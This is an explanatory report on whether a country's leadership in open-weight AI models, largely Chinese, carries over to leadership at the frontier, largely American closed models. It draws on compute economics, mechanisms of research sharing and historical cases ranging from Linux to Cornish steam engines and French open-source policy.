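# Does leadership in open-source AI models lead to leadership at the AI frontier?

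## What are open models, and what does it mean to lead at the frontier?

An open model is an artificial intelligence model that its developer has published for others to download, run and change. The models behind the best-known AI products, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are closed, meaning the company keeps them on its own computers and sells access to them. Chinese companies now publish most of the strongest open models, while American companies sell access to the most capable closed ones. Some researchers and policy analysts expect the country whose open models everyone builds on to end up with the most capable AI as well. Others expect whoever has the most computing power and the best unpublished research to lead, with open models trailing behind.

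### Weights, and what a developer can publish

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, is essentially a large collection of numbers called weights, or parameters. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of these numbers until the model predicts text well. The weights encode most of what the model has learned from its training data. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, while users without the weights depend on the company that has them.

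Running an open model can take a lot of hardware. Fortune (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.7 trillion parameters and was the largest open-weight language model available when it launched in July. At one byte per parameter, its weights alone take up 2.7 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that other open models are small enough to run on a personal device.

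A model is open-weight when anyone can download its trained parameters and run them, even if the training data and code stay secret. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a current example. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) dates the publication of its weights to 4 November 2026. Users can study the model, retrain it for a special task or run it on machines with no connection to Moonshot, and Moonshot cannot recall the copies. Some developers attach conditions to the licence, as Meta did with its Llama models.

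A fully open model comes with its weights, training code and training data, so outsiders can trace how the developer made it and try to reproduce it. Ai2, an American nonprofit research institute, released five such models, called Olmicro, on 30 November 2026. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the release also includes 1,707 checkpoints, copies of the models saved partway through training. The largest Olmicro model has 2.7 billion parameters, a thousandth as many as Kimi K3.

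A closed model is one that people can use only through a service run by its developer or a licensed partner. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, is closed. Customers send it text and get text back, but never receive the weights. Developers keep the weights secret mainly for commercial reasons. An edge in AI comes partly from training know-how and the choice of data, and *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that companies therefore have strong incentives to guard both as trade secrets.

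Many people loosely call any downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, requires an account of the training data, among other things. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied one. Arguments about who leads in open-source AI are therefore nearly always about open-weight models.

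### Compute, benchmarks, distillation and derivatives

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. For the largest Olmicro model, trained on 5.27 trillion tokens, this gives about 9 × 10²² FLOP. The main stage of that training took Ai2 roughly a week on 128 Nvidia chips. Commercial models use far more compute. Luong's list of the top models of 2025 puts Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Grok 4, from the American company xAI, at 5 × 10²⁶, about 33 times as much.

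These totals matter because a model's performance tends to rise with compute, data and size along a fairly regular curve, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. For example, Ai2 fitted a trend line to the test scores of the four smaller Olmicro models and extended it to predict the largest model's score. The prediction was within 0.3 points of the actual score of 56.5. These curves flatten, so each further gain takes more resources than the one before.

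A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models, such as a set of mathematics problems or software repairs. Different benchmarks can rank the same models differently. Mozilla reported that Kimi K3 debuted first in a website-coding ranking based on developers' blind votes, while Claude Fable 5 was well ahead of it on professional work graded by experts. Analysts therefore combine many tests into an index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, which draws on 39. Almost every score still calls for caution. Model developers run many of the tests themselves, and public questions can end up in training data, so some testers use private benchmarks whose questions they never publish.

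The frontier, as measured by an index, is the highest general capability that any model has reached at a given time. In practice, only publicly available models count, because outsiders cannot test the others. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. The Hangzhou company DeepSeek used worked answers from R1, the reasoning model that made it famous in January 2025, to train smaller models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which are much cheaper to run. Distillation requires the stronger model's answers but not its weights, so a developer with customer access to a closed model can attempt to distill it.

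A derivative is a modified version of a published model, such as one trained further on legal documents. DeepSeek's small models were derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3. Some derivatives involve less work. One of the largest sources of derivatives is Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models in compressed or ready-to-train form, according to a survey by Hugging Face (the main website for sharing models) that Constellation Research quotes.

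### Three kinds of leadership

A country can be "ahead in AI" because its companies have the most capable model overall, the most capable open model, or the models people use most. At the start of December 2026, no single country led in all three.

Raschka compared models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a composite measure of capability designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December the American model Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, with 368 points. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was the highest-scoring open-weight model, with 337, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323.

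Use is harder to measure. Nobody can see how often people run a model after downloading it, so researchers rely on indirect measures. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) combines downloads, derivatives and each model's share of the market for running models on customers' behalf. Alibaba's Qwen models, also Chinese, have the most derivatives. Hugging Face had more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives by the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the site's latest survey. In the summer survey, Qwen had 151,448 derivatives and Google's models had 82,506.

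Estimates of the size of such a lead vary. In August Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 derivatives of its models in a statement to Fortune (2026), about twice Hugging Face's figure from the same month. Derivative counts also leave out closed models almost entirely, since outsiders do not have the weights to modify. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, covers both open and closed ones, and Mozilla found that eight of its ten busiest models in August were open-weight, seven of them Chinese. But OpenRouter's data do not include people using the ChatGPT app. China clearly leads in use among open models, but its lead across all AI is much less certain.

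### Three questions in one

The question of whether leadership in open models "leads to" leadership at the frontier can mean three things, and the same answer may not be good for all of them.

The question can be about cause, meaning whether a country with a fixed supply of chips, money and researchers would get closer to the frontier if its developers published better and more popular open models. The argument that a government should pay for open models because they will bring the country closer to the frontier depends on the answer being yes.

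The question can also be whether leadership in open models predicts later leadership at the frontier, whatever the reason. A large pool of good engineers might produce both kinds of leadership. Open releases would then be useful to forecasters, but a government that subsidised more of them would gain nothing at the frontier. Conversely, publishing models might speed up a country's research but still leave it second, because its rival has many times the computing power.

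The question can also be whether widespread use of a country's models can replace leadership at the frontier. In *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, Osaji (2026) attributes this thinking to Beijing, saying the Chinese government wants cheap, exportable, open-weight systems used around the world and accepts that the dominant power may not have the most powerful model. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise describes a rivalry increasingly about influence over the global AI ecosystem, with national security as only one part of it.

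Writers often conflate these questions. Luong makes a claim about cause, that China's open ecosystem lets its labs innovate close to the frontier despite a chip shortage. Luong also makes a claim about replacement, that data from Chinese factories and robots may compound into advantages that American companies cannot easily copy, even if those companies stay ahead on benchmarks. The second claim could be true even if the first were false.

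There are two broad positions in this debate. One, the ecosystem view, is that leading in open models helps a country reach the frontier and stay there, because outsiders test, improve and build on the published models, and the country's own developers gain from that work.

On the compute view, progress at the frontier depends mainly on computing power, money and unpublished research, and open models lag behind no matter how many people use them.

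Open models can support a country's research without being the best models themselves. Nathan Lambert, co-author of the ATOM Report, started a campaign in 2025 for the United States to invest in open models for basic research and innovation. His *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026) includes his own essay on why open models will always trail closed ones in performance. The disagreement is over how much open models help research, and whether that help is enough to offset a rival's larger stock of chips.

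Governments care about open models because they affect both influence and security. Luong warns that the United States could keep a narrow lead in capability and still lose the power to set AI's technical standards and norms. Hedlin focuses on the risks of models that anyone can download and alter, and wants Washington to make safer open-weight models a national priority. In a July 2026 speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

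## How is leadership in open models supposed to bring a country to the frontier?

People who hold the ecosystem view make two claims. The weaker claim is that open models speed up AI research, especially in the country that produces them. The much stronger claim is that the country with the best open models will go on to have the best models of any kind. Most of the detailed arguments for open models support only the weaker claim, though the people who make them sometimes write as if they had shown the stronger one.

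### The advocates

The ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) is Nathan Lambert's campaign for American investment in open models. In *Towards American Truly Open Models*, an August 2025 essay in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert argues that the United States gained its lead in AI by publishing research. Google, for example, invented and published the Transformer, the design underlying ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. American companies have since become more secretive, while Chinese companies publish their research.

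Lambert thinks this matters because closed labs can explore only some of the promising ideas and spend most of their resources on the next model. Outside researchers work on ideas that might pay off in two, five or ten years, and they need good open models to do it. If the best ones come from China, he expects American researchers and businesses to shift their attention there too.

Lambert proposed at least one American lab devoted to open models, with 10,000 or more leading-edge GPUs (the chips used to train AI), and preferably several such labs. He warned against spreading the chips over many small projects, because none of them would then have enough to train a leading model. So under the ATOM argument, a country needs a lot of chips even to lead in open models.

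The essay ends by calling open models "the foundation of AI supremacy", which sounds like the strong claim, but Lambert's forecasts are much more modest. He told Turing Post that there was no reason to think open models would catch up with closed ones, because their developers have fewer resources. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) writes that open models will by far most likely stay six to nine months behind. He values them mainly because he expects the next decade of AI research to be done with them.

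The White House took up open models in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025), shortly before Lambert launched ATOM. The plan sets a goal of having the world's most powerful AI systems and a separate goal of having "leading open models founded on American values". It gives practical reasons for the second goal. Startups can use open models without depending on a closed provider, businesses can run them on data too sensitive to send away, and academics need them for rigorous experiments. The plan also says open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in research and in parts of business. It does not argue that open models will lead to the most powerful systems.

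The plan's measures are fairly small. Officials would help create spot and forward markets for computing power, like those for commodities, so that universities and startups could avoid long contracts. They would also expand the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that gives researchers access to computing, data and models. In Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, Lambert welcomed the expansion but pointed out that the programme gives small amounts to many groups. This helps people study models but does little to help anyone build a leading one.

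Two other writers make the case from China's side. One of them, Luong, describes a "digital loop" in a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission: Chinese labs publish models, developers adapt them, and the adaptations attract more users and give the labs more to build on. Luong gives the example of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which further trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models to write video captions. The resulting model was the most downloaded on Hugging Face in late 2025. This shows wide use, but a small captioning model is far from the frontier.

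Kevin Xu (2025), in *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI*, builds on remarks by Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the software company Databricks. Xu lists three Chinese advantages: expertise, industrial data and a habit of publishing by default. Only the habit of publishing is directly relevant to the ecosystem view, since China would have the engineers and factories even if every lab kept its weights secret.

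Xu traces that habit to the close ties between Chinese labs and universities. Zhejiang University, where the founder of DeepSeek studied, requires researchers to spend time inside companies to advance. These researchers bring academic norms of sharing, and companies that let them publish find it easier to recruit them. Stoica thinks the leading US labs, by contrast, are all doing more or less the same work in secret and learn from one another mainly by poaching staff.

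The investment firm Coatue expected six large American companies to spend $365 billion on data centres in 2025. Xu suspects that a good share of this pays for duplicated work, but he gives no estimate, and the data centres also serve customers. He thinks Chinese labs still compete, and that sharing and rivalry both drive progress. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Alibaba's AI team cancelled their New Year travel, slept at the office and released a rival model eight days later.

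Luong claims only that China can innovate close to the frontier, and Xu that frontier-level progress is beginning. Neither predicts that Chinese open models will overtake the best American closed ones. Many American companies instead argue for wide use as a replacement for leadership at the frontier. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a Microsoft open letter with more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, argues that American leadership depends more on spreading AI through every industry than on having one frontier model.

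The causal claim itself combines at least four separate mechanisms. Each could work or fail without the others.

### Labs build on one another's published methods

A lab publishes a method in enough detail for others to use it. Rival labs in the same country adopt it, which saves them the time and computing power they would have spent finding it themselves. They use what they save to make their own improvements, which they also publish. If this goes on long enough, the group advances faster than labs that work in secret.

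Multi-head latent attention shows how the early steps work. When a language model writes, it refers back to each earlier token through numbers called keys and values, which it holds in memory. In long texts, this store becomes very large and limits how many users a chip can serve at once. In their May 2024 paper on DeepSeek-V2, DeepSeek's researchers described a way to shrink it. For each token, the model compresses the keys and values into one much shorter list of numbers, stores only that list, and uses it to refer back to the token. The researchers reported that the store was 93.3% smaller than in their earlier model, DeepSeek 67B.

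Moonshot adopted the technique in Kimi K2, which it published in July 2025. Its technical report compares the design with that of DeepSeek-V3, the successor to V2. Moonshot's engineers kept latent attention but halved the number of attention heads, the units that look back at earlier text, from 128 to 64, which reduced the computation needed to process long texts. They also increased the number of "experts", specialised sections of the network, from 256 to 384, because their experiments suggested this would improve performance. Another Beijing company, Z.ai, used latent attention in GLM-5 in February 2026. Neither company had to invent the mechanism, and Moonshot could spend its effort testing changes around it.

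It is harder to prove that other Chinese labs borrowed the mixture-of-experts design from DeepSeek. In these models, only a few of the subnetworks, called experts, process each token, so a model can be very large without costing much to run. Luong credits DeepSeek with popularising large models of this type among open developers, and the other Chinese labs soon had similar ones. Alibaba's flagship used 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, Kimi K2 used 32 billion of about a trillion, and a model from the Shanghai company MiniMax used 10 billion of 230 billion. But the basic idea is older than DeepSeek, and any lab short of chips would find it attractive. Latent attention is better evidence of borrowing because it has a known inventor.

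New labs also seem to catch up quickly. In a November 2025 essay that Willison (2025) quotes, Lambert observed that some Chinese companies began building large models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many came close to the best open models in just six months. One would expect this if published methods save newcomers a lot of work. But it is much weaker evidence that newcomers can pass closed models than that they can catch up with other open ones.

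The assumption most likely to fail is that the benefit stays in the country. Anyone can read DeepSeek's papers, including engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic, who can use the methods and keep their own improvements secret. Luong reports that Meta moved away from open releases partly because it feared that Chinese labs, particularly DeepSeek, had used its Llama models to speed up their own work. According to Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025), some members of the administration also thought China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans had shared.

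Lambert argues that labs in a sharing culture absorb new ideas faster. Silicon Valley engineers also trade secrets, but informally, in conversations with friends after work, while Chinese labs share on purpose and in writing, so they can settle on common standards sooner. If he is right, a new method should appear in several Chinese models well before American closed labs use it, and Chinese labs should need less and less computing power, relative to American ones, to reach a given score. The timing of adoption is very hard to check because closed labs do not publish their designs. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI adopted a Chinese method a month or a year after it was published, or had it first.

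### Outside researchers improve the default model

Researchers who can't afford to train a large model experiment on an existing open one. When most of them choose the same model, its developer gets a great deal of free research on its own product. The developer can then use the best findings in the next version, with less work than a rival whose model has a different design.

The early part of this chain has clearly happened. Qwen replaced Llama as the default model for research in both the United States and China. Lambert gives the example of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or code, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This was the most exciting area of research on reasoning models in 2025, and Lambert wrote that researchers had done most of it on Qwen.

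Researchers chose Qwen because it was already strong at mathematics, code and science. Part of the link between a model's quality and the research done on it therefore comes from good models attracting researchers, whether or not their work later improves the model. Showing that outside research helps Alibaba get ahead would require cases in which an outside group published an improvement on Qwen, Alibaba used it in the next Qwen, and other labs followed later. Lambert believes research on Llama influenced later models in this way, but concedes that Meta rarely disclosed how.

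The step from an outside discovery to a frontier model is the weakest in this argument. University groups mostly work with small models, and a method that helps a small model may fail or become unstable in a large one. Finding out can take years. Mamba, a design from university researchers that handles long texts with less computation than the standard Transformer, caused great excitement around the start of 2024. Lambert told Turing Post that early Mamba models did well on some benchmarks but wrote poor text, and that it took about two and a half years of adjustments before hybrids of Mamba-like designs and Transformers spread widely. By then Alibaba and Moonshot in China and Nvidia and Ai2 in the United States were all working on such hybrids, so both countries benefited from the outside research at about the same time.

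Secrecy about training data further weakens this path from open models to the frontier. If researchers do not know what a model has already seen, they cannot easily tell whether a new method taught it something or only brought out what it had memorised. The White House plan acknowledges that rigorous experiments often need the training data as well as the weights. This is why Lambert's essay calls for data, code and intermediate checkpoints. A country could therefore lead by a wide margin in open-weight models and still give its researchers only part of what they need.

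### Wide use brings feedback, talent and customers

Closed AI companies can see which requests fail, which answers users accept and which tasks they pay for, and can use this information to train the next model. For the ecosystem view to be right, more downloads of open models must similarly bring their developers better information, better staff or more money for training.

Feedback from users is the step most likely to fail. When a company runs Qwen on its own machines, Alibaba does not see the requests or the answers. Lambert says businesses are innovating a great deal with open-weight models in ways that outsiders can hardly observe, and the models' developers are mostly outsiders too. Many companies also install an open model once, find it good enough and never replace it, so even loyal users may have little to report. Derivatives on Hugging Face give developers some information, but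 only about what people choose to upload.

This disadvantage may be growing. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert argues that reinforcement learning has made access to real work more valuable for training. People use Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to do their jobs, and each success or failure can become a training signal. He calls this the first clear technical area in which closed labs can dominate. Chinese developers can also learn from use of their own chatbots and paid services, but these have had far fewer visits. According to Luong, ChatGPT's website had 5.7 billion visits in December 2025 and DeepSeek's had 451 million.

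The evidence on talent is better. Luong writes that popular open models helped Moonshot and MiniMax attract engineers and investors, and MiniMax's shares doubled on their first day of trading in Hong Kong in January 2026. Researchers who want recognition have a reason to prefer an employer that lets them publish.

Talent may even be scarcer than money. Lambert (2026), in *Interconnects*, quotes Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, on why no American had spent a few billion dollars to build a better open model than Moonshot's Kimi. Patel said that most of the best people already work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. He said Moonshot's staff were probably just as good as those of the American labs, but that the company had far less computing power. If he is right, the talent part of this chain has largely worked in China but has not been enough to take the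 lead.

Open weights can also win customers whom a Chinese company could not otherwise reach. Chinese developers told Lambert that wealthy American customers would not send their data to a service in China, so publishing the weights was the only way to get them to use the models. But these customers can run the models without paying the developer, and open developers have not solved the problem of earning enough from such use to pay for frontier training.

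If the whole chain worked, open models should improve fastest on the tasks people use them for most, and their developers should be able to show how that use shaped the training. Researchers with offers from closed labs would also start choosing open labs, even at lower pay.

### Tools and chips adapt to the leading models

Engineers who write software for running AI make sure that it works well with the most popular models, and chip designers do the same. Over time the leading open models become faster and cheaper to run than less popular ones, which attracts more users. A country such as China, which cannot freely buy the best American chips, can also hope that its models will become a world standard. Domestic chipmakers would then have a fixed target to design for, and their chips might eventually become good enough for frontier training.

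Chinese strategists think in terms of standards. *China's AI Gambit*, a Chinese essay translated by ChinaTalk, calls on China to help restructure the global technological ecosystem by exporting its technology and building an open-source ecosystem. Chinese companies have also built alternatives to PyTorch and TensorFlow, the basic American AI software, such as Baidu's PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore.

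The clearest evidence that chip companies see a benefit in open models comes from the United States. When Lambert asked a vice president at Nvidia why the company makes its open Nemotron models, the vice president said they keep Nvidia at the frontier of language-model research and help it sell more GPUs. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads Nvidia's applied research, told Lambert in an interview that Nvidia uses Nemotron to research how to build better computing systems and to support the wider ecosystem. Nvidia also publishes Megatron-LM, software for training large models, which Lambert says labs with hundreds of millions of dollars in funding simply use.

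The weakest step in this chain is from running models to training them. Running a finished model on a chip is much easier than coordinating thousands of chips for weeks to train a new one, so a Chinese chip could serve Qwen very well and still be a poor choice for training its successor. Popular open models also do not particularly favour domestic chips, because Nvidia has the weights too and can tune its chips for Qwen as easily as Huawei can. This chain has the least direct evidence of the four. It would look much stronger if Chinese labs trained their best models on Chinese chips, and if the cost of doing so fell faster than the cost of training on Nvidia's.

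### From faster research to the frontier

Even if all four mechanisms work, they support only the weak claim until someone shows that they speed up a country's progress enough to bring it to the frontier. A country's effective computing power is roughly the number of operations it can run multiplied by how efficiently its methods use them. A country with a fifth of its rival's computing power would therefore need methods five times as efficient to catch up.

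The real gap can be larger than that. Going by Luong's figures, Alibaba would have needed methods about 33 times as efficient as xAI's for Qwen3-Max to match the effective compute of Grok 4. This compares only two models, and it leaves out data quality and the many experiments that come before a final training run. Alibaba can't narrow such a gap by publishing methods that xAI also adopts, because they make both companies more efficient and leave the ratio between them unchanged. Openness helps a country catch up only to the extent that its own labs learn more from it, or learn sooner, than foreign labs do.

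Consistent with this reasoning, Lambert thinks open models could still win only through a fundamental discovery, such as a way for many developers to train expert modules separately and then merge them, or a drop in training costs by a factor of 100 or more. Merging would particularly help open developers, since each could contribute a part it could afford to train. Cheaper training would less clearly favor them, because a closed lab could use the same discovery with far more chips. The closed lab would lose its lead only if extra computing power no longer added much capability.

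He thinks such a discovery is most likely in China, because so many labs there build on one another's work, and that American companies could do little to compete with that system if it succeeded. He also admits that the difference between the two systems might not matter in the long run.

In February 2026, he thought the lag would most likely hold steady. By the spring, he wrote in Interconnects that he expected American closed labs to pull clearly ahead, though he was surprised that their lead had not already grown, given how much more computing power they have. In a June essay there, he rejected the idea that self-improving AI will give closed labs an advantage that others can't overcome. He expects the largest effects of open models to come more slowly, through basic research and the spread of AI around the world.

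## What do the historical cases of open technology show?

Supporters of open models often argue from the history of software, and above all from Linux, the free operating system that runs most of the internet. Jared Dunnmon's January 2025 paper, "A Fork in the Road for AI's Linux Moment", makes the comparison in its title. A July 2026 essay in Fortune likens the dispute over open AI to the one over free software in the 1980s, when critics warned that publishing code would make computers less safe. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* credits America's lead in software to four open technologies: Linux, Apache (which delivers web pages), OpenSSL (which encrypts traffic) and TCP/IP (the basic rules of the internet).

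A precedent supports the ecosystem view only if it shows that a country led in an open technology and later led at the technical frontier, partly because of that openness. The famous software cases mostly fail the last condition. Some much older cases, from steam engines and steel, meet it better.

### Linux and Android

In 1991, Linus Torvalds, an undergraduate at the University of Helsinki, released the first version of Linux with its source code, the text that programmers write and edit. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, had already written GCC, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. Thousands of other programmers then improved both.

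Finland did not become a leader in operating systems or cloud computing as a result. American companies gained far more, because they had the data centres to run Linux on and the customers to pay for it. The American military gained too. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* lists Army smartphones, Navy warships and missile-warning satellites that run on systems derived from Linux. But the United States was already ahead in software when Linux appeared, thanks to companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, which sold closed products. OpenSSL grew out of code by two programmers in Australia. R Street's list is better evidence that Americans used open software well, wherever it came from, than that publishing it put them ahead.

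Supercomputers offer a fairly clean test, because almost all of them have run Linux for more than a decade. Between 2013 and 2022, the world's fastest machine was first in China, then the United States, then Japan, then the United States again. All of those machines ran Linux or a system derived from it, so the choice of operating system can't explain who was ahead, while chips and budgets explain much more.

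Contributing the most code does not seem to help much either. Huawei was the largest contributor to Linux 6.1 in December 2022, ahead of Intel, according to Kevin Xu's history *Chinese Open Source* (2026). By then the US government had cut Huawei off from American chips and from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that made the chips Huawei designed, and its standing among Linux programmers did not help it get around these restrictions.

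Google released Android, its phone operating system, as open source in 2008. According to The Wire China's *China's Open Source Problem* (2020), Samsung, Huawei and Xiaomi all sold Android phones by 2020. These manufacturers got a good operating system for free, and Google got its search engine and app store onto most of the world's phones. Apple kept the iPhone's system closed and did very well at the expensive end of the market. Since America led with both the open system and the closed one, Android cannot show that openness helps a country reach the frontier.

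Google's power over Android came from the closed services around the open program, as Huawei's case shows. In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on a trade blacklist, and Huawei lost access to Google's apps and services. It could still legally copy the Android code, but a phone without those services was hard to sell outside China. Huawei turned to an operating system it had been developing since 2015, and by October 2024, Xu writes, the new version of that system contained no Android code. A company that publishes only a model's weights does not have this kind of control over its users.

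### PyTorch and the transformer

Most AI researchers write and train their models with PyTorch, a software library that Facebook, now Meta, released in early 2017. It handles the calculus and the communication with the chips, so a researcher can describe a new design in a few dozen lines. Meta benefited because outsiders improved the library and new recruits already knew it. Its rivals benefited at least as much. OpenAI made PyTorch its standard tool in 2020, and DeepSeek also builds its models with it. Meta handed control of PyTorch to the Linux Foundation in 2022, whose *Open Source and the Future of AI* (2026) still counts it among the critical projects for AI. The United States again led in both the tool and the models, but Meta did not make the best models.

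The transformer is an even clearer case of rivals gaining from open technology. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, described the design in a June 2017 paper, "Attention Is All You Need". Any group with enough chips and data could use it. OpenAI built its GPT models on it (the T stands for transformer) and in November 2022 released ChatGPT, which left Google hurrying to catch up. Chinese labs also build on the design.

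The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that every AI system now in the headlines exists because researchers shared their work. This is hard to dispute for the field as a whole, but it doesn't show that publishing favours whoever publishes. Lambert counts the transformer as a reason for America's lead, and the first companies to profit from it were mostly American. But those companies also had the money, engineers and chips, and researchers in China could read the paper on the same day as those in America.

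The United States led in computing before and after each release, so none of the four cases can show a country moving up. Economic historians have studied some groups that did move up.

### Furnaces, engines and steel mills

In *Collective invention* (1983), Robert Allen named the practice of rival firms freely telling one another how their equipment works while each makes small improvements to a common design. He found that between 1850 and 1875, ironmakers in Cleveland, in north-east England, told competitors how they had built their blast furnaces and how well each one performed. Builders saw that taller furnaces and hotter air saved fuel, so they made each new furnace a little taller and its air a little hotter. The firms spent very little on dedicated research.

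Cornwall's tin and copper mines are the best-documented case. The mines needed steam engines to pump out water, and coal was expensive there because it came by sea from Wales. Engineers judged an engine by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot on a bushel of coal. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) traces the rise in duty from about 9.5 million for the best engine of 1772 to the 26 million that James Watt's patented design eventually reached. Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, charged a third of the value of the fuel the engine saved and refused to let Cornish engineers build on the design.

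Watt's patent expired in 1800. For the next decade the mine owners enjoyed the savings and neglected their engines, so ending the monopoly was not enough to restart progress. In 1811 a group of mine managers started a monthly journal, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, that reported the design, operation and duty of each engine. A year later Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure engine in Cornwall and did not patent it. Others copied and improved it. Between 1821 and 1844 the average duty rose from 28 million to more than 50 million, and the duty of the best engines rose from 47 million to more than 100 million. Cornish engineers took out only 14 of the 873 British steam-engine patents granted between 1750 and 1852.

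Nuvolari gives three reasons for the sharing. There was no good theory of steam engines, so comparing many engines was the best way to find out what worked. Investors usually owned shares in several mines and gained from an improvement at any of them. And engineers worked freelance, so a good published record brought them more work.

Trevithick's engine arrived at almost the same time as the journal, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from sharing and how much from high-pressure steam. Still, the case fits the ecosystem view far better than Linux does. Bessen and Nuvolari (2017), in *Diffusing New Technology without Dissipating Rents*, conclude that Cornwall took the world lead in steam engineering after the journal began. But this lead could not save the county's mines, whose copper output peaked in the mid-1850s before cheaper deposits elsewhere undercut them.

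Bessen and Nuvolari also describe how the United States used sharing to overtake Britain in steel production. Henry Bessemer patented a cheap way of making steel in Britain in 1855. In 1866 the holders of the American rights pooled their patents. Licensed mills got plans for a plant and could send people to train at an existing one, but they had to open their own works to the pool. Their top engineers met often to compare notes. Over the next decade the price of American steel rail, minus the cost of the iron in it, fell from $122 to $27 a ton. American production caught up with Britain's by 1879 and then passed it.

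This is probably the best historical precedent for the strong claim, but sharing was not the mills' only advantage. A steep tariff kept out British rails, and American railways were buying huge quantities. The mills also limited their sharing to fellow members under a contract, which left out steelmakers in Sheffield.

The sharing did not last. In 1877 the steel pool stopped seeking new members and tried to use its patents to keep competitors out. Sharing had also declined earlier in American weaving. In the early years of the power loom, mechanics copied one another's machines with little objection, and William Gilmour, who built the most successful design, let another mechanic have the drawings for $10. The time to weave a yard of coarse cloth fell from 15.9 minutes in 1819 to 8.3 in 1835. But once power looms had replaced handlooms and British imports in the market for coarse cloth, around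 1833, the number of loom patents rose sharply, and the important inventions of the next two decades were all patented.

Bessen and Nuvolari explain the timing with a simple model. Suppose a new technology makes a product for c₁ per unit, less than the old one costs, but the firms using it can't yet supply the whole market. The old producers then set the price, P. If one of these new firms finds an improvement that lowers its cost to c₂, it earns P − c₂ per unit, ignoring the cost of capital, whether or not other firms have the improvement too. Sharing doesn't reduce its profit and may bring something useful in return. Once the new technology has taken over and firms can expand freely, competition pushes the price down to about c₁. A firm then earns c₁ − c₂ per unit if it keeps the improvement to itself, and nothing if it gives it away.

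AI companies are arguably still in the early stage. Their models compete with human labour and older software, and a shortage of chips limits how many customers they can serve. If so, they lose fairly little by sharing their models now, but they will lose much more as models compete mainly with other models.

### France's 2012 rule

Most economic research on open-source software studies jobs, firms and cost savings, which are easier to measure than distance from the frontier. In September 2012, France's prime minister instructed government departments to consider open-source software whenever they bought new technology or made major revisions to existing systems, in order to save money. *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness* (Nagle, 2019) used this rule to estimate how a sudden increase in government demand for open-source software affects a country.

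Nagle counted contributions to GitHub, the main website for sharing code, from France and 20 other European countries between 2009 and 2016. He subtracted the change in the other countries from the change in France after the rule, a method called difference-in-differences. The rule appeared to add at least 599,000 French contributions a year. If each was a single line of code, hiring programmers to write them would have cost nearly $20 million.

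A large country can pull away from the average in absolute numbers just because every country is growing, so two further checks matter. Nagle built a "synthetic France", a weighted mix of other countries that almost exactly matched France before the rule, at about 20,660 contributions a month. After the rule, the real France had more contributions than the synthetic one in most months. He also looked at Italy, which had passed a very similar law one month earlier but never enforced it. Italian contributions did not rise measurably.

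Anyone in the world can use code written in France, so Nagle also looked for gains that stayed in the country. He estimates that the rule created an additional 23 to 42 IT startups a year, an increase of 9% to 18%, and raised IT employment by 6.6% to 14% a year. Applications from France for US software patents fell by 5% to 16%. These figures are much less certain than the count of contributions. The jobs estimate implies 48 to 102 new IT jobs for each newcomer to GitHub. Nagle defends the estimate by arguing that GitHub captures only a small part of the new open-source activity, but he acknowledges that none of his methods alone establishes the causal chain from the rule to jobs.

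"Open Source Software and Global Entrepreneurship", a later study of many countries by Nataliya Langburd Wright, Nagle and Shane Greenstein, found that more technology firms started up in the year after a country's GitHub activity rose. It also found that open source added to a country's existing strengths but didn't make up for missing ones.

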